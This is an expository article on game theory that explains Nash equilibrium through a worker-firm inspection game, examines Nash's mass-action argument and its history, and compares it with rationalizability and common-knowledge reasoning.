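# The mass-action interpretation of Nash equilibrium, and whether bounded rationality justifies it better than perfect rationality does

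## Games, mixed strategies and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the outcome of a person's choice depends on what other people choose. Its most widely used idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices, one for each participant, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Economists use it to study auctions and price competition, political scientists to study voting and arms control, and biologists to study conflicts between animals.

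Nash equilibrium is named after the mathematician John Nash, who developed the idea as a graduate student at Princeton. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, took about a page to define it and to prove that every game of a very broad class has one. He published much less about why people would reach an equilibrium. His doctoral thesis of the same year contains two arguments, both of which Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) quote in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. In the first, perfectly rational players deduce the equilibrium. In the second, which Nash called the "mass-action" interpretation, large groups of ordinary people learn from experience which choices bring higher payoffs. The first became the standard argument, and for some forty years hardly anyone knew of the second. Game theorists still disagree about which gives the better reason to expect equilibrium,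 and much of the disagreement depends on exactly what the terms mean.

### A worker and a firm

Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) set out the definitions that game theorists still use. A game has a finite set of players. Nash also called them "positions", a useful word because different people can fill the same position (buyer, goalkeeper, employer) on different occasions. Each player has a finite set of pure strategies, which are definite courses of action. A profile lists one strategy for every player, and a payoff function gives each player a number for every profile. This is called the strategic form of the game. The players choose without seeing one another's choices, and Nash's theory also assumes that they neither communicate nor form coalitions, so they cannot make binding promises.

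Payoffs measure how much a player wants an outcome, on a scale where a gamble is worth the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A player is indifferent between a sure payoff of 6 and a gamble with a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of 0, because the payoffs already account for any dislike of risk.

In one version of the inspection game, a worker chooses whether to work or shirk, and at the same time a firm chooses whether to inspect her or trust her. *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard version with four quantities: the wage, the worker's cost of effort, the revenue from her work and the cost of an inspection. This example sets them at 10, 4, 20 and 2. The firm pays the wage unless it inspects and catches her shirking. The table lists the worker's payoff first.

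| | Firm inspects | Firm trusts |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker works** | 6, 8 | 6, 10 |
| **Worker shirks** | 0, −2 | 10, −10 |

If she works, she gets 10 − 4 = 6 whatever the firm does. If she shirks and the firm trusts her, she keeps the whole wage and the firm has paid 10 for nothing. The two payoffs add up to 16 in one cell and −2 in another, so this is not a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded the subject, had largely limited their notion of equilibrium in non-cooperative games to two-person zero-sum games.

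A best reply is a strategy that pays a player at least as much as any other, given what the others do. If the worker works, the firm's best reply is to trust her, which pays it 10 instead of 8. If the firm trusts her, her best reply is to shirk, which pays her 10 instead of 6. If she shirks, the firm's best reply is to inspect, which loses it 2 instead of 10. If the firm inspects, her best reply is to work, and the pair are back where they started. Merlone, Orlando and Dal Forno (2024), in *Dynamical inspection game with continuous strategies*, call this a "cycle of retaliations". In each of the four cells, at least one player could do better by switching strategy.

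### Mixed strategies and Nash's condition

The solution is to let players choose at random. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's pure strategies, with the probabilities adding up to one. A pure strategy is the special case in which one probability is 1. If players randomize independently, the probability of each cell is the product of the probabilities of the strategies that define it, and a player's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs across the cells, weighted by the cells' probabilities.

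If the worker and the firm each toss a fair coin to choose an action, each cell has probability 1/4. The worker's expected payoff is (6 + 6 + 0 + 10) / 4 = 5.5, and the firm's is (8 + 10 − 2 − 10) / 4 = 1.5. Neither coin toss is a best reply to the other. Against a firm that inspects half the time, the worker gets 6 from working and an average of 5 from shirking, so she would do better to always work. Against a worker who shirks half the time, the firm gets an average of 3 from inspecting and 0 from trusting, so it would do better to always inspect.

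Nash's 1950 definition covers mixed and pure strategies alike: an equilibrium is a profile in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of all the others. In 1951 he gave an equivalent condition that is easier to check. Write *p*(*a*; *s*) for what a player would get from the pure strategy *a* while everyone else kept to the profile *s*. Then *s* is an equilibrium if and only if, for every player and every pure strategy *a* that the player uses with positive probability,

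*p*(*a*; *s*) = the largest value of *p*(*b*; *s*) over all of that player's pure strategies *b*.

In words, a player uses a pure strategy only if no other would give a higher payoff against the profile. The two versions agree because a mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it. That average equals the highest available payoff only if every pure strategy with positive weight gives that payoff. Putting any weight on a worse strategy, as the coin-tossing worker does, lowers the average.

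### The only equilibrium of the example

Let *y* be the probability that the firm inspects. The worker's expected payoff is 6 from working and 10 × (1 − *y*) from shirking. These are equal when *y* = 0.4. If the firm inspects less often than that, her only best reply is to shirk, and if it inspects more often, her only best reply is to work.

Let *x* be the probability that the worker shirks. The firm's expected payoff is 8 × (1 − *x*) − 2*x* = 8 − 10*x* if it inspects and 10 × (1 − *x*) − 10*x* = 10 − 20*x* if it trusts. These are equal when *x* = 0.2.

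In equilibrium, neither side plays one strategy all the time. If the worker were sure to work, the firm's only best reply would be to trust her, and then she would shirk. The cycle above also rules out a worker who always shirks and a firm that always inspects or always trusts. Each side must therefore use both of its strategies, and by Nash's condition the two must give it the same expected payoff. This happens in only one profile, where the worker shirks 20% of the time, the firm inspects 40% of the time, and each earns 6 on average. In the general formulas given by Nosenzo and colleagues, the probability of shirking is the inspection cost divided by the wage (here 2/10), and the probability of inspection is the cost of effort divided by the wage (4/10).

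If the worker always worked and the firm always trusted her, the firm would do better, earning 10, and the worker would still earn 6. But the players in a non-cooperative game cannot make an enforceable contract to do this, and if the firm always trusts the worker, she has a reason to shirk.

Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game, meaning one with finitely many players who each have finitely many pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium in pure or mixed strategies. The theorem would be false if it covered only pure strategies, since the worker and the firm in the example have no equilibrium in them. It also doesn't extend to all infinite games. If two people each name a whole number and the higher number wins a prize, there is no equilibrium, because at least one of them could always do better by naming a higher number.

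The theorem allows a game to have more than one equilibrium. Suppose a couple have lost each other in a four-floor department store, and each must pick a floor to search. Any floor will do if both pick it, so both going to the second floor is an equilibrium, as is both going to any one of the other three. Knowing all the equilibria would not help either of them decide where to go.

### The puzzle of the mixed equilibrium

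The lost couple have a clear reason to stay with an equilibrium once they expect it. If she is going to the second floor, he would only hurt himself by going to the third. The worker has no such reason to keep to her 20%. When the firm inspects 40% of the time, she earns 6 whether she works, shirks or mixes the two in any proportion. In the seminar recorded by Kuhn and colleagues, John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with Nash, said that a player in a mixed equilibrium has infinitely many other best replies, and that this makes such equilibria "potentially unstable".

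Yet the worker's exact odds matter to the firm. If she moves from 20% to 25%, the firm gets 5.5 from inspecting and 5 from trusting, so it should inspect every time, and the two are no longer in equilibrium. Only 20% leaves the firm indifferent, and she has no motive to keep it indifferent.

Stranger still, the formulas imply that if the cost of an inspection doubles from 2 to 4, the equilibrium rate of shirking doubles to 40% and the rate of inspection doesn't change. So the worker is supposed to change her behaviour even though her payoffs are the same, while the firm inspects as often as before despite its higher costs.

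Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, offer a test for an equilibrium: if all the players announced their strategies at once, nobody would want to reconsider. The worker and the firm pass this test. But in a mixed equilibrium, players may have no wish to reconsider their odds and still have had no reason to choose them. Merlone and colleagues find this kind of equilibrium hard to interpret for a single pair of players, but easier if 20% is the proportion of shirkers in a large workforce.

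### Rationality and knowledge

Any answer to the puzzle, and any argument for equilibrium, depends on what the players are like. In the sense relevant to games, a perfectly rational player has beliefs about what the others will do, chooses whatever maximizes expected payoff given those beliefs, and can carry out any reasoning this requires, however long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes an agent with complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the ability to solve the resulting optimization problem. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that this standard would require someone betting on a remote digit of π to compute that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize was worth.

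Perfect rationality in this sense does not make a player's beliefs about the others correct. A worker who believes that the firm inspects three times in ten expects 7 from shirking and 6 from working. If she is perfectly rational she shirks, even if the firm in fact inspects every day and she will get nothing. Equilibrium requires more, because her choice must be a best reply to what the firm actually does and not only to what she thinks it does.

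The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave the name "bounded rationality" to the choices of agents with limited information and a limited capacity for calculation. The term covers many different theories that have little in common beyond rejecting perfect rationality. A boundedly rational worker may not know what an inspection costs the firm and may never have calculated an expected payoff. She may simply remember that she was caught shirking twice last spring, or notice that a colleague who shirks seems to be doing well.

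A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, though each student may think that she alone knows it. Once a student announces it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

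The difference between mutual and common knowledge can change what people do. Suppose that several friends at a barbecue can see one another's faces but not their own, and that exactly two of them, Ann and Bob, have sauce on their faces. Everybody sees at least one messy face, so everybody knows that there is one. But for all Ann knows, her own face is clean, in which case Bob would see no messy face. She therefore does not know that Bob knows. Now the cook announces that at least one person is messy, and asks anyone who knows they are messy to wipe their face when a bell rings. At the first ring nobody moves. Ann reasons that if her face were clean, Bob would have seen only clean faces and wiped his own, so she must be messy. Bob reasons the same way about her, and at the second ring they both wipe their faces. The cook told them only what each already knew, but without the announcement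 neither could have worked out that their own face was messy.

Games call for the same kind of reasoning, because each player is trying to predict someone who is also predicting them. Suppose the worker and the firm both know the payoff table. To predict her choice, the firm must also know that she knows the table and is rational. Her choice depends on what she expects the firm to do, so the firm must also know something about what she knows about it, and so on through higher levels of knowledge. Assuming that the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge means assuming all of these levels at once.

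Nash's definition states the condition a strategy profile must meet to be an equilibrium, but it doesn't explain how players would come to choose such a profile. Nosenzo and colleagues ran their inspection game in a laboratory with payoffs that put the probabilities of inspecting and shirking both at 75% in the one-shot equilibrium. In their baseline sessions, employers inspected 70% of the time, close to the prediction, but employees shirked only about 46% of the time. The same pairs played repeatedly, which allows other equilibria, so the gap doesn't refute Nash. It does make it hard to treat the computed equilibrium as a forecast without further argument. The employee may not know the employer's costs, the employer may be wrong about the employee, and when both play the equilibrium probabilities, neither has any reason to keep to their own.

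## Nash's mass-action argument, premise by premise

Nash put the mass-action argument near the end of his thesis, in a section meant to connect equilibrium with things people can observe. The argument takes up about two typed pages, and nearly everything of interest in it is in the assumptions. It contains very little mathematics because its last step is a condition Nash had already derived on page 4.

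He starts with what he does not assume. The participants need not have "full knowledge of the total structure of the game", and they need neither the ability nor the inclination to reason their way through it. They do have to gather evidence from experience about how well each of their strategies pays. The argument then rests on five premises, which Nash states in running prose:

1. Each position in the game has its own population of participants.
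2. Whenever people play the game, chance picks one participant from each population, and people in different positions do not collaborate.
3. Each population uses each pure strategy with a stable average frequency.
4. The participants learn what each of their pure strategies earns on average.
5. Knowing this, they use only the strategies that earn the most.

### The derivation

Write *c*(*a*) for the share of a population that uses the pure strategy *a*, and *s* for the population state, which is the full list of shares in all the populations. Since chance does the pairing and nobody coordinates, the probability that one play of the game brings together the strategies *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, one from each population, is the product of their shares:

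*c*(*a*₁) × *c*(*a*₂) × … × *c*(*a*ₙ).

The same formula gives the probability of a profile when *n* individual players randomize independently. So someone who uses *a* earns on average exactly *p*(*a*; *s*), the payoff from *a* against the mixed strategies in *s*, even if nobody in any population has ever tossed a coin. The participants learn this number for each of their strategies and use only the best. Therefore, for every strategy *a* in every population,

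if *c*(*a*) > 0, then *p*(*a*; *s*) = the largest value of *p*(*b*; *s*) over all the strategies *b* open to that population.

This is Nash's condition for an equilibrium, with shares in place of probabilities, so if all five premises hold, the population state is an equilibrium.

### Workers and firms in large numbers

Suppose a city has thousands of workers and thousands of firms, and every day each worker goes to a randomly chosen firm. The payoffs are those of the inspection game above. The table gives the average payoff to each strategy in three population states.

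| Population state | Working | Shirking | Inspecting | Trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% shirk, 20% inspect | 6 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 20% shirk, 20% inspect | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 20% shirk, 40% inspect | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the first state, a shirker keeps the full wage of 10 on four days out of five and so averages 8, while a colleague who works gets 6. The firms face the same odds as they did against the coin-tossing worker, so they would do better to inspect. Half the workers and four fifths of the firms are therefore using the worse of their two strategies, and those shares cannot last if workers and firms know the averages and act on them. In the second state, the firms have no reason to change, but the workers do. The third is the only state in which nobody would gain by switching.

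Workers and firms both earn 6 there only by coincidence. Just before the argument, Nash points out that multiplying a position's payoffs by any positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the game essentially the same. Each participant compares only their own strategies, so a worker never has to know what an inspection costs, or even that it costs anything.

### What each premise contributes

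With a population in each position, the equilibrium percentages can describe how often its members choose each action. The populations also let participants use their experience to guide later choices. A worker who meets a different firm every day can shirk on Monday without making Tuesday's firm more suspicious, whereas the fixed pairs in Nosenzo and colleagues' experiment could build up or spoil a reputation. Nash also gives each position a single payoff function, which implicitly assumes that all the workers have the same wage and the same dislike of effort.

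The probabilities can be multiplied because players are paired at random and do not collaborate. Suppose that word of coming inspections leaks out and that workers shirk only when they know no inspector is coming. It could still be that 20% of workers shirk and 40% of firms inspect. But out of every 100 pairings, 20 would match a shirker with a trusting firm, 40 a worker with an inspecting firm, and 40 a worker with a trusting firm. Shirkers would earn 10 every time. Inspecting firms would earn 8 and trusting firms about 3.3. The shares would be exactly those of the equilibrium, yet people on both sides would have reason to change.

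If frequencies are stable, players have a fixed number to learn. Suppose instead that firms inspect 20% of the time from January to June and 60% from July to December. A worker who looks back over the year will correctly find that shirking averaged 6, the same as working. That average doesn't help her choose, because she should have shirked in the first half, when shirking paid 8, and worked in the second, when shirking paid only 4.

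The learning premise requires participants to know the average payoff to every strategy open to them, including any that nobody currently uses. Nash does not say whether they find this out by trying the strategies, by asking or by watching others.

The final premise is the closest to perfect rationality, because Nash assumes less about what players know and how far they can reason but still has them maximize. Giocoli (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, contrasts Nash's participants, whom he calls "learning human beings", with the fully informed "demi-gods" of the standard theory. The contrast is fair with respect to their knowledge of the game, but Nash's participants also know their averages exactly and never use a strategy that is even slightly inferior. If people tolerated a loss of up to 1 before switching, any state with between 10% and 30% shirking and between 30% and 50% inspecting could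 last indefinitely.

### Stability without convergence

Nash assumes that the frequencies are stable, introducing this premise with the words "Let us also assume". He does not prove in the thesis that the frequencies will settle down or describe how they change over time. His argument shows only what a settled state must look like.

The gap matters because the other premises do not by themselves lead people to equilibrium. If 50% of workers shirk and 20% of firms inspect, and everyone learns these averages and switches to their better option at the same time, then all the workers shirk and all the firms inspect. From there the two populations cycle through the same four cells as the single worker and firm did. Simultaneous switching is an extreme case, and gradual switching may end differently, but Nash does not specify how people switch. His existence theorem does not fill the gap, since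 an equilibrium can exist without anyone reaching it.

Giocoli writes that Nash suggested the learning process would eventually converge to an equilibrium, if it converged to anything. That conditional claim is a reasonable paraphrase of Nash. But Giocoli also describes players who watch their opponents' strategies and gradually adjust their own. The thesis describes neither behavior; in it, people learn payoffs while the frequencies stay constant. Later work gives reason not to assume convergence. Hart (2008), in *Dynamics and Equilibrium*, reports that the possibilities of converging to a Nash equilibrium are severely limited when participants do not know one another's payoff functions, and Nash allows for that ignorance.

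### Nash's own qualifications

In one of three remarks after the derivation, Nash says that the populations need not be large, provided the assumptions still hold. In practice, this condition is hard to meet. With only three firms, one firm's change of policy moves the inspection rate by a third. When the members of a small population play among themselves, each person's choice changes the mix of strategies she faces.

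Nash also says that in economics or international politics, groups may be in a non-cooperative game "without being aware of it", and that their unawareness helps to make it truly non-cooperative. People who do not realize that they affect each other will not negotiate. A worker in the city may take the risk of inspection as given, and never connect it with how often she and thousands of others shirk. This is Nash's furthest departure from the perfectly rational player, because someone who does not know that she is in a game cannot reason about what the other players believe.

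Nash concedes that the participants' information, their use of it and the stability of the frequencies will all be imperfect, so he expects only "some sort of approximate equilibrium". He does not say how close the approximation will be, and it can be poor. For example, if workers have each shirked ten times while firms inspect at the equilibrium rate of 40%, they will have been caught four times on average. But about 38% of them will have been caught three times or fewer and found that shirking paid better than working, while about 37% will have been caught five times or more and found the opposite. If all of them went by their own ten trials, at least 38% would shirk, almost twice the equilibrium share, and the firms would then do best to inspect every time. Larger samples make each worker's estimate more accurate, but the true payoffs are equal in a mixed equilibrium, so even a tiny error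 is enough to make a worker prefer one action to the other.

### Did Nash have best-reply adjustment in mind?

Several game theorists have read a process of change into the passage. Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, treats the equilibria in Nash's passage as simply the stationary points of the best-response dynamics. In this model, a few people in each population reconsider at any moment and switch to a best reply to the current mix of strategies, without anticipating what others will do next. Bernergård and Wärneryd (2011), in *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability*, find the same reading in Leonard's *Reading Cournot, Reading Nash* (1994) and Young's *John Nash and evolutionary game theory* (2011).

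In the model of the city, if 50% of workers shirk and 20% of firms inspect at the start, workers move toward shirking and firms toward inspecting. If both sides reconsider at the same rate, 62.5% of workers are shirking by the time 40% of firms inspect. After that, workers gradually return to work, while firms keep moving toward inspection.

Hofbauer's statement is mathematically correct, since under this rule a population state is stationary exactly when it is an equilibrium. It is less convincing as a reading of Nash, who wrote nothing about who reconsiders, how often, or what happens to the shares out of equilibrium. Bernergård and Wärneryd's remark that he says "nothing very explicit" about dynamics is closer to the text. The process also cannot be inferred from the conclusion, because other rules have the same stationary states. Jörgen Weibull, an economist at the 1994 seminar recorded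 by Kuhn and colleagues, said more cautiously that Nash's remarks suggest identifying equilibria with stationary, or perhaps dynamically stable, states in models of boundedly rational adjustment. Even that does not hold for every kind of adjustment, since people who only copy strategies already in use can settle on an inferior one because nobody has tried the alternative. Nash rules this out by assuming that people learn what all their strategies earn.

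Nash could have described a process of adjustment. Around 1950 George W. Brown of the RAND Corporation was devising step-by-step procedures for computing the equilibria of zero-sum games, and Hofbauer points out that one of them, fictitious play, is mathematically equivalent to the best-response dynamics. Nash's own thesis contains a rule that turns one profile of mixed strategies into another by giving weight only to the best or nearly best strategies. But he uses the rule to prove that equilibria exist, and he does not mention it in the mass-action pages.

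### The comparison with Cournot

An older theory did describe the steps. In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed two proprietors who sell water from mineral springs and decide separately how much to sell. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, works through a version in which the price is 8 minus the total amount sold and the water costs nothing to produce. If the second proprietor sells nothing, the first does best to sell 4. The second then does best to sell 2, the first to sell 3, the second to sell 2.5, and so on, until each sells about 2.67. Each is then making a best reply to the other, so Cournot had found what is now called a Nash equilibrium for one market. Martin Shubik, a fellow student at Princeton, recalled that as soon as he saw Nash's new concept, he told Nash it was Cournot.

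Economists mostly disliked Cournot's account of how the proprietors reach equilibrium. At every step, each proprietor treats the other's output as fixed, and the other then changes it. William Fellner, in a 1949 book on oligopoly, objected that nobody rational would keep making this mistake. Nash's argument avoids the objection because his participants treat the frequencies they face as stable, and he assumes they are. But this assumption leaves him without an account of how participants reach equilibrium, which Cournot's sequence of steps provided.

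The settings also differ. Cournot's two proprietors face each other repeatedly, so each, unlike a worker who meets a new firm every day, has reason to think about how the other will respond. To calculate a best reply, a proprietor must also know how the price depends on total sales, whereas Nash's participants need only a record of their own earnings.

For this last reason Streb finds a closer precedent in another chapter of Cournot's book, about a monopolist who cannot observe the demand curve. The monopolist experiments, raising the price when sales respond weakly and lowering it when they respond strongly, until neither change brings in more revenue. Streb suggests that two proprietors could find their equilibrium in the same way. He shows that neither would want to move once there, but not that their experiments would lead there, since each would be experimenting in a market that the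 other kept changing. Nash does not show that players would reach equilibrium either.

### How the passage was lost and found

The *Annals of Mathematics* received Nash's article on October 11, 1950, five months after the thesis, and published it in September 1951 without the interpretive pages. Harold Kuhn, who had been a graduate student with Nash and who chaired the 1994 seminar, considered those pages and the first six to be the most important in the thesis. Nobody seems to know why the article left them out. According to the record by Kuhn and colleagues, when Kuhn asked Nash, he could not remember. Nash said that his supervisor, Albert Tucker, had changed the form of the thesis, and wondered whether someone had pruned the article to suit a mathematics journal. Streb suspects that the editors wanted to save space, and Giocoli that mathematicians and economists had different ideas of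 what mattered.

Scholars also disagree about whether the omission made any difference. Equilibrium caught on slowly. Giocoli cites a count of only 63 citations to Nash's 1950 paper from 1966 to 1983. He blames the missing pages, at least in part, because economists of the 1950s wanted to know how a market gets to equilibrium, and mass action was the part of Nash's work that addressed this. In his 1959 book, which brought the concept into the theory of competition among a few firms, Shubik conceded that equilibrium "does not explain how or why the individuals move to this point". The game theorist Ken Binmore takes the opposite view. He thinks the passage would have reminded economists of Cournot's discredited adjustment process, and that they accepted equilibrium because Nash's published work let them stop worrying about adjustment.

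Giocoli's case has a weakness. The economists he describes wanted an account of adjustment, which Nash had assumed away. A similar idea was also available to them in print. As Streb notes, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted in their 1957 textbook that equilibrium might describe behaviour if trial and error led people to "a set of mores and patterns of behavior" that no individual had reason to abandon. This did little to change how economists thought about equilibrium, although a passing remark in a textbook is a weak test of what Nash's own two pages might have done.

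The idea returned through biology in 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price published a theory of animal conflict in which large numbers of animals meet at random and play a game. The animals inherit their strategies rather than learning them. Payoffs are numbers of surviving offspring, so strategies that do well become more common. According to Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with Nash and Harsanyi, the two biologists did not at first realize that their central concept was related to Nash equilibrium (his remarks are recorded by Kuhn and colleagues). Their concept includes a requirement that Nash's argument lacks. Suppose a few mutants appear whose strategy does just as well against the established one as the established one does against itself. The established strategy must then do better against the mutants than they do against each other, or the mutants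 may spread. The biologists therefore considered from the beginning what happens after a disturbance, which Nash had not done.

Game theorists noticed the connection only when they went back to the thesis. Leonard drew attention to the passage in 1994, which Hofbauer calls "a big surprise". Weibull's *The Mass-Action Interpretation of Nash Equilibrium* (1994) was devoted to the argument, and the Nobel prize brought more readers the same year. Myerson (1999) lists seven essays on Nash's work published between 1994 and 1996, the last of them Binmore's introduction to a collection that reprinted the missing pages. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) say that Nash anticipated the evolutionary approach, and Young says that his work laid its foundations. Hart's *Nash equilibrium and dynamics* (2011) says more modestly that the thesis contains the "germs" of later developments. This fits the history better,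 since Maynard Smith and Price had built their theory without the thesis.

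## Rational prediction and rationalizable strategies

Nash's second argument begins on page 23 of the thesis, directly after the mass-action pages, and concerns a game that people play only once, so they have no earlier plays to learn from. Nash assumes instead that the players are perfectly rational and know the whole structure of the game. He asks what a "rational" prediction of their behaviour would have to be like and sets three requirements. The prediction should be unique, the players should be able to deduce it and make use of it, and knowing from it what the others will do should not lead a player to depart from it.

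Suppose a theory of rational play predicts that the worker works and the firm trusts her. The worker can deduce the prediction, so she knows that the firm will trust her and she shirks, and the prediction fails. A prediction of any profile in which somebody is not playing a best reply fails in the same way, so a prediction that everyone knows can come true among rational players only if it is an equilibrium. Eric van Damme, an economist at the 1994 seminar recorded by Kuhn and colleagues, said that a theory of rational behaviour that prescribed anything else would be "self-destroying". He traces the reasoning to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who used it in 1944 for two-person zero-sum games. They thought it insufficient for other games, where people might form coalitions or pay one another outside the rules. Nash avoided that difficulty by defining non-cooperative games as ones in which players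 cannot do these things.

The argument shows that if rational play has a unique prediction, and all the players can work it out, then the prediction is an equilibrium. It doesn't show that such a prediction exists. A popular variant, in which the players talk before the game and agree on what each will do, has the same limitation. They will keep the agreement only if it is an equilibrium, which is a good reason not to agree on anything else but doesn't guarantee that they will agree. The variant also doesn't fit Nash's setting, where the players cannot talk.

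Van Damme lists three assumptions behind the argument: the players actively randomize, they know the game and its solution, and the solution is unique. Harsanyi made the first easier to accept by showing that a player's mixed strategy can represent the other players' uncertainty about what that player will do, so nobody has to randomize. The second combines two different kinds of knowledge, since a player can read the game off a payoff table but is supposed to deduce the solution. Nash knew that many games lack a unique solution, and he limited his claim accordingly.

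### Solvable games

The argument in Nash's thesis ends with "the concept of a solution defined before", and in his terminology not every game has a solution. By his definition, which also appears in the 1951 article, a game is "solvable" if replacing one player's strategy in any equilibrium with that player's strategy from any other equilibrium always produces an equilibrium. The solution is then the set of all the game's equilibria. A player in such a game does not need to know which equilibrium the others have in mind, because any equilibrium strategy of hers forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategies of theirs.

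Any game with a single equilibrium is solvable, including the game between the worker and the firm. Nash also notes that every two-person zero-sum game is solvable. The game played by the couple lost in the department store is unsolvable, because combining his strategy from one equilibrium with hers from another puts them on different floors. Nash gives a harsher example of the same problem, in which two players get 1 each if they match and lose 10 each if they don't.

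Even a solvable game can have a solution that rules nothing out. In another of the 1951 examples, each player's payoff depends only on the other's strategy. Since neither player can affect their own payoff, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and the solution is the set of all strategy pairs.

For unsolvable games Nash thought that good informal reasons could sometimes narrow the field. His article includes a game with two equilibria in pure strategies, worth (1, 2) and (2, 1) to the players, and remarks that tests "show a tendency" toward the first. Mismatches in this game are costly, and a player who thinks the other equally likely to go either way loses less by aiming for that equilibrium. This may well be what a sensible person would do, but it does not follow from the three requirements. (How a population comes to settle on one equilibrium out of several is a different question,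 which belongs with mistakes and noise.)

### What rationality implies by itself

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what one can infer about a game from the players' rationality and information, without assuming that a unique prediction exists. Both papers appeared in the July issue of *Econometrica*.

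Bernheim assumes that each player has a conjecture, which is a set of probabilities for the others' choices, and maximizes expected payoff given that conjecture. He also assumes that the payoffs are common knowledge, as is the fact that everybody behaves this way. These assumptions limit which conjectures a player can hold.

A small game in Osborne and Rubinstein's *A Course in Game Theory* (1994) shows how. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and the row player's payoff is listed first.

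| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let *q* be the probability that the row player assigns to Left. Top then has an expected payoff of 3*q* and Middle has 3 × (1 − *q*). At least one of these is always 1.5 or more, while Bottom's payoff is 1. No conjecture makes Bottom a best reply, so a rational row player never uses it.

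The column player would choose Left only if Bottom seemed reasonably likely. Knowing that the row player is rational, the column player rules Bottom out and chooses Right. The row player knows both that the column player is rational and that the column player knows the row player is rational, and so expects Right and chooses Middle. Only Middle and Right are left, and together they form the game's equilibrium. Each round of reasoning requires one more layer of knowledge than the round before.

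The general procedure is the same:

1. For each player, strike out every strategy that is not a best reply to any conjecture.
2. Among the strategies that remain, strike out every one that is not a best reply to any conjecture confined to the others' remaining strategies.
3. Repeat until a round removes nothing.

The strategies that survive are called rationalizable. In a finite game, each player has at least one, and the order of elimination does not affect the result. If any conjecture is allowed, a strategy fails the test exactly when it is strictly dominated, meaning that some other strategy, possibly a mixed one, gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. For example, Bottom is strictly dominated by a coin toss between Top and Middle, which gives an average payoff of 1.5 in either column.

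Nash had already used iterated elimination in his 1951 article, where he observed that no equilibrium can involve a dominated strategy, and that eliminating one player's strategies may make it possible to eliminate another's. Together with some other arguments, this reduced a simplified three-man poker game to four unknown probabilities. But Nash used elimination as a shortcut for finding equilibria, whereas Bernheim and Pearce took the surviving strategies as the solution.

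An equivalent definition avoids rounds. Given a set of strategies for each player, all of these strategies are rationalizable if each is a best reply to some conjecture confined to the other players' sets. Any strategy a player uses in an equilibrium is therefore rationalizable, because the sets can consist of the strategies used in that equilibrium.

The second definition also allows a fairly exact comparison with Nash's argument. Suppose we predict only that everybody will play some rationalizable strategy. Rational players can deduce this, and knowing it gives nobody a reason to play anything else, because every best reply to a conjecture about rationalizable strategies is itself rationalizable. The prediction therefore meets two of Nash's three requirements and fails only uniqueness. Whatever his argument adds to rationality and common knowledge of it comes from requiring a unique prediction.

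### The theorem

To state the link with rationality precisely, theorists often replace common knowledge with common belief. Common belief has the same endless layers, but each requires only that players be certain of something, and they can be certain of something false.

According to the theorem, if the players are rational and this is common belief, each of them plays a rationalizable strategy. Conversely, for any combination of rationalizable strategies, there are beliefs under which rational players, whose rationality is common belief, choose that combination. The converse is more damaging to Nash's argument, because it means that no further reasoning from the same premises could rule out any rationalizable strategy. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, credit the formal proofs to a 1984 paper by Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang, who published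 their results in 1988, and to a 1985 paper by Bernheim.

Brandenburger and Dekel also show that common knowledge of rationality produces a kind of equilibrium, which seems at first to rescue the equilibrium approach. Suppose a mediator privately recommends a strategy to each player, and the players may disagree about how the mediator chooses the recommendations. The arrangement is an equilibrium of this kind if each player always finds it best to follow the advice. The strategies that players can end up using in such arrangements are exactly the rationalizable ones. Brandenburger and Dekel present this result as a justification for the equilibrium approach.

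This concept is far from Nash equilibrium, though, because its definition doesn't require the two players to agree on the probabilities of the mediator's recommendations. The worker may be certain that whenever the mediator tells her to shirk, the firm has been told to trust her. The firm may be certain that whenever it is told to inspect, she has been told to shirk. Both will follow the advice, and if the mediator tells her to shirk and the firm to inspect, the firm will catch her.

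### May conjectures be correlated?

With three or more players, which strategies are rationalizable depends on whether a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated. An example from Brandenburger and Dekel can be retold as a bet. One player chooses up or down and another chooses left or right. A third, who cannot see their choices, bets on up, down, or a match, which means up and left or down and right. A correct bet on up or down pays 1, and a correct bet on a match pays 0.7. If the third player bets on a match, the other two get 2 each for matching and nothing otherwise. If the third player bets on up or down, the first player gets 1 for up and nothing for down, and the second gets 1 for left and nothing for right.

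Suppose the third player must treat the two choices as independent. If the probability of up is *p*, the better of the two simple bets pays the larger of *p* and 1 − *p* on average. The chance of a match is a weighted average of *p* and 1 − *p*, so it cannot exceed the larger of them, and a bet that pays only 0.7 for a match is always worse than the better simple bet. Once the match bet is eliminated, the first player does best to go up, the second to go left, and the third to bet on up, so only one outcome remains.

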